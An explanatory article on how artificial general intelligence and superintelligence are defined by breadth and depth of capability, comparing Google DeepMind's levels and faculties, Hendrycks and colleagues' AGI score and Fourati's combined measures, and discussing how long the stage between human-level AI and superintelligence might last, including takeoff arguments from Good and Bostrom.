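# Definitions of artificial general intelligence by breadth and depth of capability, and how long a human-level stage would last

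## What AGI, breadth, depth and the human-level stage mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed standard for how wide that range must be or how closely the AI must match humans, and people often use the term for quite different machines. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains. The human-level stage is the period between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. Estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries. These estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they define "AGI" and "superintelligence" differently, which changes when the stage begins and ends.

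### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Gubrud feared that fully automated weapons production would set off an arms race between roughly equal powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge, and usable in almost "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as it could take a person's place in this work.

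Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, he coined it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, published in 2007 with the phrase as its title. The book describes AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This description differs from Gubrud's and does not mention humans. Later definitions still tend to emphasize either which jobs a machine could take over, as Gubrud did, or what it could learn, as Goertzel's book did.

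Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a name that distinguished their aim from narrow AI, meaning programs that solve one specific kind of problem. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human at chess but can't plan a holiday. In the 1990s, a low point for the field, the broader aim was somewhat disreputable. Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for "a nutcase".

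### Breadth, depth and how to judge an all-rounder

AGI differs from narrow AI in breadth, the range of tasks or abilities that a system covers, which many authors call generality. Depth, also called performance or proficiency, is how well the system performs within a task or ability. A system can have a great deal of one and very little of the other. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

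Somebody who cares only about breadth can therefore hold that AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes this view. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, since the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet to learn, an objection that concerns neither breadth nor depth.

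A definition also has to settle breadth, depth and whom to compare against, as a sports club would when judging whether somebody is a good all-round athlete. The club first chooses the events, say sprinting, distance running, jumping, throwing and swimming, and these set the breadth. How fast the athlete runs and how far she throws is the depth. But times and distances mean little without other people to compare her with, and the verdict depends heavily on whether those people are adults picked at random, members of an athletics club or Olympic finalists. In AI research, this comparison group is the human baseline.

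The club then needs a combining rule to turn the five results into one verdict, such as the average, a majority of events or the weakest event. Suppose Anna beats 99, 97, 95 and 90 per cent of adults in the first four events but only 20 per cent in swimming, while Ben beats 60 per cent in all five. On average, Anna is the better all-rounder, with a score of about 80 to Ben's 60. If the club requires a majority of events above the median, both pass. If it requires even the weakest event to be above the median, only Ben passes. The combining rule also interacts with breadth, because Anna would pass under all three rules if swimming were taken off the list.

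AI researchers would call Anna's profile uneven or jagged, because she is far above most people in some abilities and below them in others. The combining rule hardly matters for somebody like Ben, but it can decide whether today's AI systems, whose profiles are jagged, count as AGI.

Burnell and colleagues, for example, divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would take the same tests under the same conditions. The result is a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. They prefer this profile to an average because, they argue, a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They distinguish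 systems that fall below the median in at least one faculty, systems above the median in every faculty, and systems at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage it (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be larger, but it cannot exceed half and is probably well below that. A machine with this profile would therefore be unusual among adults, although "median human level" suggests a typical one. Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of their sample, which is true for each faculty separately but not necessarily for all ten at once.

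It also matters whether a test measures a language model alone or the whole system around it. A model usually works inside a harness, the software that handles its memory, tools and requests, and the same model can do much better in one harness than in another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness. They admit this is awkward, because a system could then count as more intelligent just for having better tools, a little like a person who is given a calculator.

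### Superintelligence, and whom it has to beat

The upper end of the human-level stage also needs a baseline. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997), a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The baseline is the best person in each field. No human comes near meeting it across fields, since the best physicist and the best negotiator are different people. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions from an organisation that tests AI systems, similarly defines a superintelligence as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans.

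Other definitions compare the machine with a group, such as a large body of experts working together. A machine could outdo each of ten thousand chemists individually and still get less chemistry done than all of them together. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the largest group, setting a threshold at the point where a single AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation. He put "strong superintelligence" higher still.

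The gap between the individual bar and the group bar depends on what counts as one system, because software can be copied. If a thousand copies of a machine count as a single superintelligence, a machine that has passed the best individual may need little more than extra computers to pass a large group. If each copy counts separately, the group bar could be much further off.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean what he would call ASI. If the term is used that way, there is no human-level stage to measure.

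### What decides how long the stage lasts

The length of the human-level stage depends on where AGI and superintelligence are defined to begin, and on how fast the technology advances from one to the other.

The same AI progress can produce a longer or shorter human-level stage depending on how AGI and superintelligence are defined. Suppose AI passes the median adult in its weakest ability in year 0, the best living expert in every field in year 6, and a large group of experts in year 8. If AGI means passing the median adult and superintelligence means passing the group, the human-level stage lasts eight years. If superintelligence instead means passing the best expert in every field, the stage lasts six years. If AGI means equalling the best experts and superintelligence means passing the group, it lasts two.

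Real definitions differ at least this much. METR uses "AGI" for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even in complicated projects that last for months. Under this definition, the human-level stage starts late and is therefore short. But if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, the stage has lasted about three years so far.

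How long the human-level stage lasts also depends on the human range, the difference in performance between a weak or ordinary human and the best human in one field. Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If the human range is that narrow, a machine improving at a steady pace would pass through it quickly, which is a reason to expect a short stage even if AI never speeds up its own development.

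### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines would pass through human level quickly is older than the term AGI. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician Irving John Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could presumably design a better one again. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent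 machine within the twentieth century (also quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

Good's date was wrong, but that does not refute his argument. A more serious problem for estimating how long the human-level stage would last is that his machine is already far above every human when the explosion begins, which is roughly where that stage ends. His argument implies a short stage only if we also assume that a machine merely as good as human engineers at designing machines would be enough to start the explosion.

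Gubrud gave some reasons to think it would. A machine with human reasoning ability would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability". He also thought AI would probably develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence altogether, in which case there might be no human-level stage.

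Good's argument also depends on a single ability, designing AI. A system could be excellent at that and poor at much else, so the explosion might start before the system met a strict definition of AGI. "Unquestionably" is too strong, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Later writers were more careful. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, claimed only "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

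### Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow transitions

Bostrom's 2014 book put time spans on the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which he and others call the takeoff. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets out the simple model behind these classes:

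rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort makes intelligence grow twice as fast if the difficulty stays the same, but the growth rate doesn't change if the difficulty doubles too.

Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and people, and later because the AI itself would do most of the work. After the "crossover", when the AI contributes more than people do, he expected recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the research that produces better AI) to begin. He also thought that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, might fall. A human-level machine could quickly read the entire internet, or its owners could buy it more hardware. He concluded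 that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that a slow one could not be ruled out.

Some of this is now out of date. A commenter below the summary asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers now train language models on enormous quantities of internet text long before the models match people at everything, so most of the gain from that reading comes before the human-level stage. The commenter also argued that a project that could gain a lot from more computers would probably have bought them earlier.

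The summary's author also found the argument unconvincing, because it assumes that the crossover is near or that growth would be explosive even before it. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement would arrive sooner by about that much. A tool can contribute to its own development for years, but the effect won't be dramatic until the tool does a large part of the work.

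The fast class has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a rise from below human level to far above it within hours or days "simply absurd", because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly expected faster thinking to be held back by slower processes that it could not speed up. These are good objections to a rise within minutes or days, but they are much weaker against one that takes months or years, which would leave time for many experiments.

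At the other end, much of the discussion no longer includes takeoffs lasting centuries. AISafety.info, a site with introductions to AI safety, reports that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years. Writers still label these durations differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, call a takeoff of some months fast and one of some years slow, whereas Bostrom would call both moderate. AI Impacts, a research group, finds the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred "generally ambiguous", and cites an attempt by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to define them better. He proposes calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That can be checked, but it measures the economy, which might take a long time to make use of machines that are already superintelligent.

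A commenter on the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* leans towards the terms "long duration" and "short duration" instead, and towards measuring the time between levels of capability. One span the commenter cares about runs from AI that triples a laboratory's research labour to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. Progress between two such points could be smooth and still take very little time.

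## Google DeepMind's levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates AI systems separately on depth and breadth. They started from nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from what they thought those definitions got right or wrong.

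### Six principles for a definition

The Google DeepMind researchers argue that a definition of AGI should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. That rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a program that has a mind and understands things, since scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. It also rules out the part of Gubrud's definition that requires the complexity and speed of a brain.

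Morris and colleagues also argue that a definition should cover both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the language models of 2023 AGI because of their generality. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, doesn't yet perform well enough for its generality to count.

Morris and colleagues require an AGI to perform cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and they include in it learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would make a system more general, but a system without one can still be an AGI. An AGI therefore doesn't have to work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of five tests the AI researcher Gary Marcus had proposed.

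The remaining principles concern how to apply the definition. A system qualifies if it could do the tasks, even if the law prevents people from using it for them. The tests should consist of tasks people value in real life, including artistic and social ones, even when these are hard to score. A definition should also include stages on the way to AGI, like the standard levels of driving automation.

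### The grid of 2023

Performance has six levels and generality has two, narrow and general. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. These are the levels, with some of the systems that Morris and colleagues placed on them:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
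|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
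| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none; this would be superintelligence |

The placements date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues called them approximate. They judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. The best language models therefore appear twice on the full grid, as Emerging AGI and, for those few tasks, as Competent Narrow AI.

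The ratings describe a system's best performance, which may be better than what its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might only be Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write good instructions for it. This is slightly awkward for their principles, since they want to judge a system by its potential but also with tests that resemble real use.

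Having levels lets people who define AGI differently use the same grid. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI at Emerging. They put Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Competent, and OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work, at Exceptional. The dispute over whether AGI had arrived in 2023 is then partly about which level should be called AGI. If AGI starts at Competent, the human-level stage consists of levels 2, 3 and 4.

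Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI was still five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). One reason he gave was that models that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad also make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

### Which tasks, how many, and which adults

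Morris and colleagues want to test generality with a broad set of tasks covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity. They want testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. They don't specify the tasks or propose a benchmark.

They are also unclear about how many tasks a system must pass. Each level requires a minimum performance on "most" tasks, and at one point they would accept a system that passes the majority of the benchmark. But they also expect the right share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and they hesitate to adopt a fixed rule such as 90%. They also write that to show a system isn't an AGI at a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system with uneven abilities could pass the majority test and fail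 this one.

The skilled adults are people who have the skill in question. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in the language. It's harder to say who counts as skilled at drawing, and Morris and colleagues seem to forget that the comparison is with skilled people. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images are better than most people could produce, but Expert should mean the 90th percentile of people who can draw. Most people can't draw very well, so outperforming them is weak evidence of how DALL-E 2 would compare with illustrators.

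These choices can determine whether a system counts as Competent AGI. For example, a system might perform at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and at the 30th percentile on the other 40.

| Reading of the rules | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the tasks must reach the level | 60 of 100 reach the 50th percentile, and the same 60 reach the 99th | Exceptional AGI, so Competent as well |
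| At least 90% of tasks must reach it | only 60 of 100 do | Emerging AGI |
| More than half, and learning new skills is compulsory | depends on whether learning is among the 60 | Exceptional or Emerging AGI |
| More than half, after testers add 20 tasks at which the system is weak | 60 of 120, exactly half | Emerging AGI |
| The average percentile must reach it | 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 30 = 71.4 | Competent AGI |
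| At least 90% of tasks, but compared with all adults | all 100 are above the 50th percentile | Competent AGI |

Averaging is a common way to combine results, though Morris and colleagues don't propose it. The last row shows the case where only 40% of adults have the skill that each weak task requires, and the system beats everyone who lacks it. On each of those tasks, it then beats that 60% of adults and 30% of the other 40%, or 72% in total. The system now passes every task without having improved at anything.

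Under the simple majority rule, this system skips the Competent and Expert levels, because it passes the 99th percentile on the same tasks where it passes the median. If the same rule applied at the top of the grid, a machine could be a superintelligence while mediocre at 40% of what people do, which few people would accept. A rule of about 90% fits better with the remark about a very high percentage, and is probably closer to what Morris and colleagues had in mind. But it puts a system that is outstanding at most cognitive tasks in the same cell as the 2023 ChatGPT, which is also hard to accept.

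### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of generality

Part of the trouble is that the grid has only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that anybody who wants to forecast an AI agent's impact has to know how general it is. They propose five levels, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task:

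| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one task, such as a single game, with no transfer to similar ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | a Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks in all domains | none |

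They are right about the columns, but less so about the definition behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, and that range can be wider or narrower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use a range, but they write only of "mastery" at the lower levels and of operating "successfully" at the higher ones, without a percentile or a human baseline. If each of the 100 tasks stood for a domain, the system in the example would be at G.5 if the 30th percentile counts as success, and at G.4 if it doesn't.

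The scales are more informative together. One could describe that system as G.4 at the 99th percentile and G.5 at the 30th, rather than just "Emerging" or "Exceptional."

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy separately, as Morris and colleagues do. The Waymo car is less general than either chatbot but needs less supervision, so a machine that can work alone isn't necessarily close to AGI.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

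Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg drew this distinction in an interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, which The Decoder summarises in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

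Minimal AGI belongs roughly at Competent AGI, where Morris and colleagues had put Legg's older definition. Nearly all adults have the skills for tasks that most people perform, such as following a story or planning a trip, so on these tasks the typical adult does about as well as the median skilled adult. But minimal AGI covers fewer tasks than the grid does, so a minimal AGI could be very bad at tax law, as most people are.

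Legg is stricter about how many tasks a system must pass. In his proposed test, the system has to pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to every detail of the system have to search for months without finding a weak point. The system with 40 weak tasks would fail if most people did even one of them better.

Full AGI belongs at the top of Exceptional AGI. The 99th percentile may even be too low a threshold, because far fewer than one trained composer in a hundred writes a symphony that people still play a century later. Full AGI still falls below the Superhuman level, because it has to match the best people but needn't outperform all of them.

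According to The Decoder, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If he's right and AGI is defined as minimal AGI, the human-level stage would last at least that long, because AI would still have to get from full AGI to superintelligence. This is an expert's judgement from an interview, so it deserves some weight, but the figures are rough.

Legg has written that by AGI he means "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus complains in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this moves the goalposts from when the two discussed the term a year earlier. A forecast that specifies minimal or full AGI is less open to that complaint.

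### The cognitive framework of 2026

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed ten faculties, which are Google DeepMind's successor to the grid. Morris and Legg worked on both. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also divides human cognition into ten abilities, but it combines them into a single score.

Burnell and colleagues took their list of ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science research on people. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties. Each of the ten has subdivisions. Memory, for instance, includes knowing facts, recalling particular events, remembering to do something later and forgetting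 what is out of date.

Parts of the list fit machines awkwardly. People read with their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives text directly, so Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also list control of a body or robot under generation, although the 2023 principles made physical tasks optional. They would measure speed and attitudes to risk separately. They think creativity may be too hard to isolate, but the list includes some of the abilities it draws on.

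Their protocol for comparing a system with people also sets conditions for the tasks. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. It should stay private so that no model can have learned the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Tools can also distort a result. For example, if a system could search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test would measure how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

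### Results so far

Burnell and colleagues did not apply the protocol to any real AI system. The three profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. To get more tests, they announced a competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

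One of the winning entries in the executive functions category was a set of simple games. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes one in which the player either gathers resources each day or spends several days building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In another game, a simplified Pokémon battle, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn but then tried alternatives for about ten turns, and the rules had reversed by the time it returned to that match-up.

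All five people who tried the battle games found them easy, but five testers are far from a demographically representative sample. Both models are fairly small, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. zxsimon also admits that the games may not predict how well a model does real work.

A separate study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), compared real models with human test norms. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st in perceptual reasoning. Those three figures would average around 66, well above the median, even though almost everybody beats the models at perceptual reasoning. The study also found that human tests don't track the models' progress well, because they are too easy for the models' strongest abilities and too hard for their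 weakest.

### How much of the 2023 grid the framework repairs

The human baseline is now much clearer. The 2023 levels compared systems with skilled adults, who were different people for each task, whereas Burnell and colleagues would use one general sample for every task. But this makes a high percentile easier to reach on specialised skills. For example, reading computer code is on the list of abilities. If 5% of the sample can do it, the top 1% of the sample is the top fifth of those who can. A system at the 99th percentile of the sample would therefore be at about the 80th percentile of people with the skill, which would have made it only Competent under the 2023 levels.

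The framework also partly settles which tasks count. Under the framework, learning is a separate faculty, so a system can no longer make up for poor learning by being good at many other things. This matters for current models, which Hassabis described in February as "kind of frozen" once their developers release them, according to Observer.

Burnell and colleagues want to see every faculty above the median, but they leave open how to combine the tasks within each one, so the question of how many tasks a system must pass partly remains. The simplest method they mention is to aggregate the tasks. Suppose the earlier system, with 60 strong tasks and 40 weak ones at the same percentiles, has ten tasks per faculty. If the weak tasks make up four whole faculties, the system is below the median in those four. If every faculty instead has six strong tasks and four weak ones, each averages 71.4, and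 the system is above the median in all ten.

Burnell and colleagues also do not say which profile would amount to AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, has since said that AGI has no universally agreed definition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

The new framework has no equivalent of the old grid's Superhuman level. Its highest profile is the 99th percentile in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty in that person's score is hard to estimate, and even a good sample is unlikely to include the most capable people alive. Their tests could therefore help show when the human-level stage has begun, but not when it has ended.

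## The AGI score built on ten human abilities

Five months before Google DeepMind published its ten faculties, 33 researchers proposed a list of ten human abilities that, unlike DeepMind's, can be used to decide whether a system is an AGI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the work, and his co-authors on *A Definition of AGI* include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The paper defines an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (roughly, breadth and depth) of a well-educated adult. Such a system scores 100%. The score excludes physical skills and the specialised knowledge people need for particular jobs.

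### Where the ten abilities come from

Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory using factor analysis, a statistical method of searching for a few underlying abilities that could explain why people's results on many tests correlate.

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, number series and picture puzzles. Vocabulary and history correlate at 0.7, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. Number series and picture puzzles also correlate at 0.7, but every other pair correlates at 0.4. The simplest explanation is that vocabulary and history draw on one ability, and the two kinds of puzzle draw on another. If every test reflects its ability equally well, the two abilities must correlate at 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. People who know a lot therefore tend to reason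 well, which is a reason to place a more general ability above both.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell made much the same division, between fluid intelligence, which is reasoning in novel situations, and crystallised intelligence, which is learned knowledge and skill (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*). More than a century of such analyses has produced a theory with three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. By the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time followed this theory, at least implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to psychologists who dispute it.

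### Test items and the results of 2025

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points. These are the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's main models of 2023 and 2025:

| Ability | Examples of test items | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | count the r's in "raspberry"; find the warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
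| Mathematics | word problems; competition algebra; calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated card-sorting rule that changes without warning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reverse a list; say where the stove is after a video of a kitchen | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retell a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
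| Visual processing | find the flat pattern that won't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech in a noisy pub; say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy a text; react to a blue flash; close browser tabs with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills and are often all-or-nothing. For example, four of the retrieval points are for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). A model earns them only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, when it can't search the internet. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), so it gets none of the four. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition.

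The human baseline varies from test to test. On the speed tests, a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. In science, it needs the top mark in American Advanced Placement exams, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at about the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. The mathematics includes multivariable calculus, which plenty of well-educated adults have forgotten or never learned. Most graduates would probably score below 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues concede describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list rather than someone who merely has a degree.

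GPT-5's score is 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points are for seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 got nothing because it couldn't process images or sound. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, which are now well behind the strongest systems. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects GPT-5.4, a later model, to score higher, especially on memory, if it works inside a harness. He doubts that it would reach 100%, but he didn't run the tests.

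Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident. He and Hiscott think that only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, and that ordinary research and engineering will solve the rest. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, compared with an average of 88.9% for people. But the best models of 2025 were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, so Khoja and Hiscott had little progress to extrapolate from on that task.

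### How 57% can become zero

Each ability is scored out of 10, so GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 average 57% of the human standard. If AGI required a majority of abilities to meet the full standard, GPT-5 would not qualify, because only two of the ten do (reading and writing, and mathematics). If the overall score were that of the weakest ability, it would be 0%.

The geometric mean is a compromise between the average and the weakest ability. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten results, expressed as fractions. Uneven results lower it, and a single zero makes it zero, so GPT-5, which scores 0% on memory storage, also scores 0% under this rule. The geometric mean of its other nine results is 58%.

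Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets strengths make up for a complete lack of some essential ability. He replaces it with a family of averages, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten results:

combined score = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak abilities even more. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the score of the weakest ability. Fourati computes the score for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which come to 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

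He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, not 0%, because he replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of the human standard. He also starts from a total of 58%, but the 16% depends mostly on the floor. With the 57% profile, a floor of one thousandth gives 31%, one millionth gives 15% and one billionth gives 8%. Nobody can measure a model's memory to one part in a million, so there's no good way to choose among these floors. His combined score is much less sensitive to the floor and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

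Fourati also argues that his scores agree better with other difficult tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to his 24% for GPT-5 than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems, which is close to his 7%. This is weak evidence, because he uses a different test for each model and a percentage score on a set of puzzles need not equal a percentage of human ability.

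A bigger problem for the strict rules is that they depend heavily on how the abilities are divided. Hendrycks and his co-authors count storing memories and retrieving them separately, whereas Jolakoski and colleagues list "long-term storage and retrieval" as one broad ability. Combining the two would leave nine abilities and give GPT-5 20% for long-term memory. The table's last column shows the effect of combining them, and the column before it shows the effect of raising storage alone from 0% to 30%, which Fourati also tried.

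| Combining rule | GPT-5 as scored | Storage at 30% | Storage and retrieval merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% | 46% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 30% | 20% |

Merging the two memory abilities raises GPT-5's geometric mean by 54 points but its average by only four, with no change to the model. Fourati is right that the average hides serious weaknesses, but his alternatives depend heavily on how the list of abilities is drawn up.

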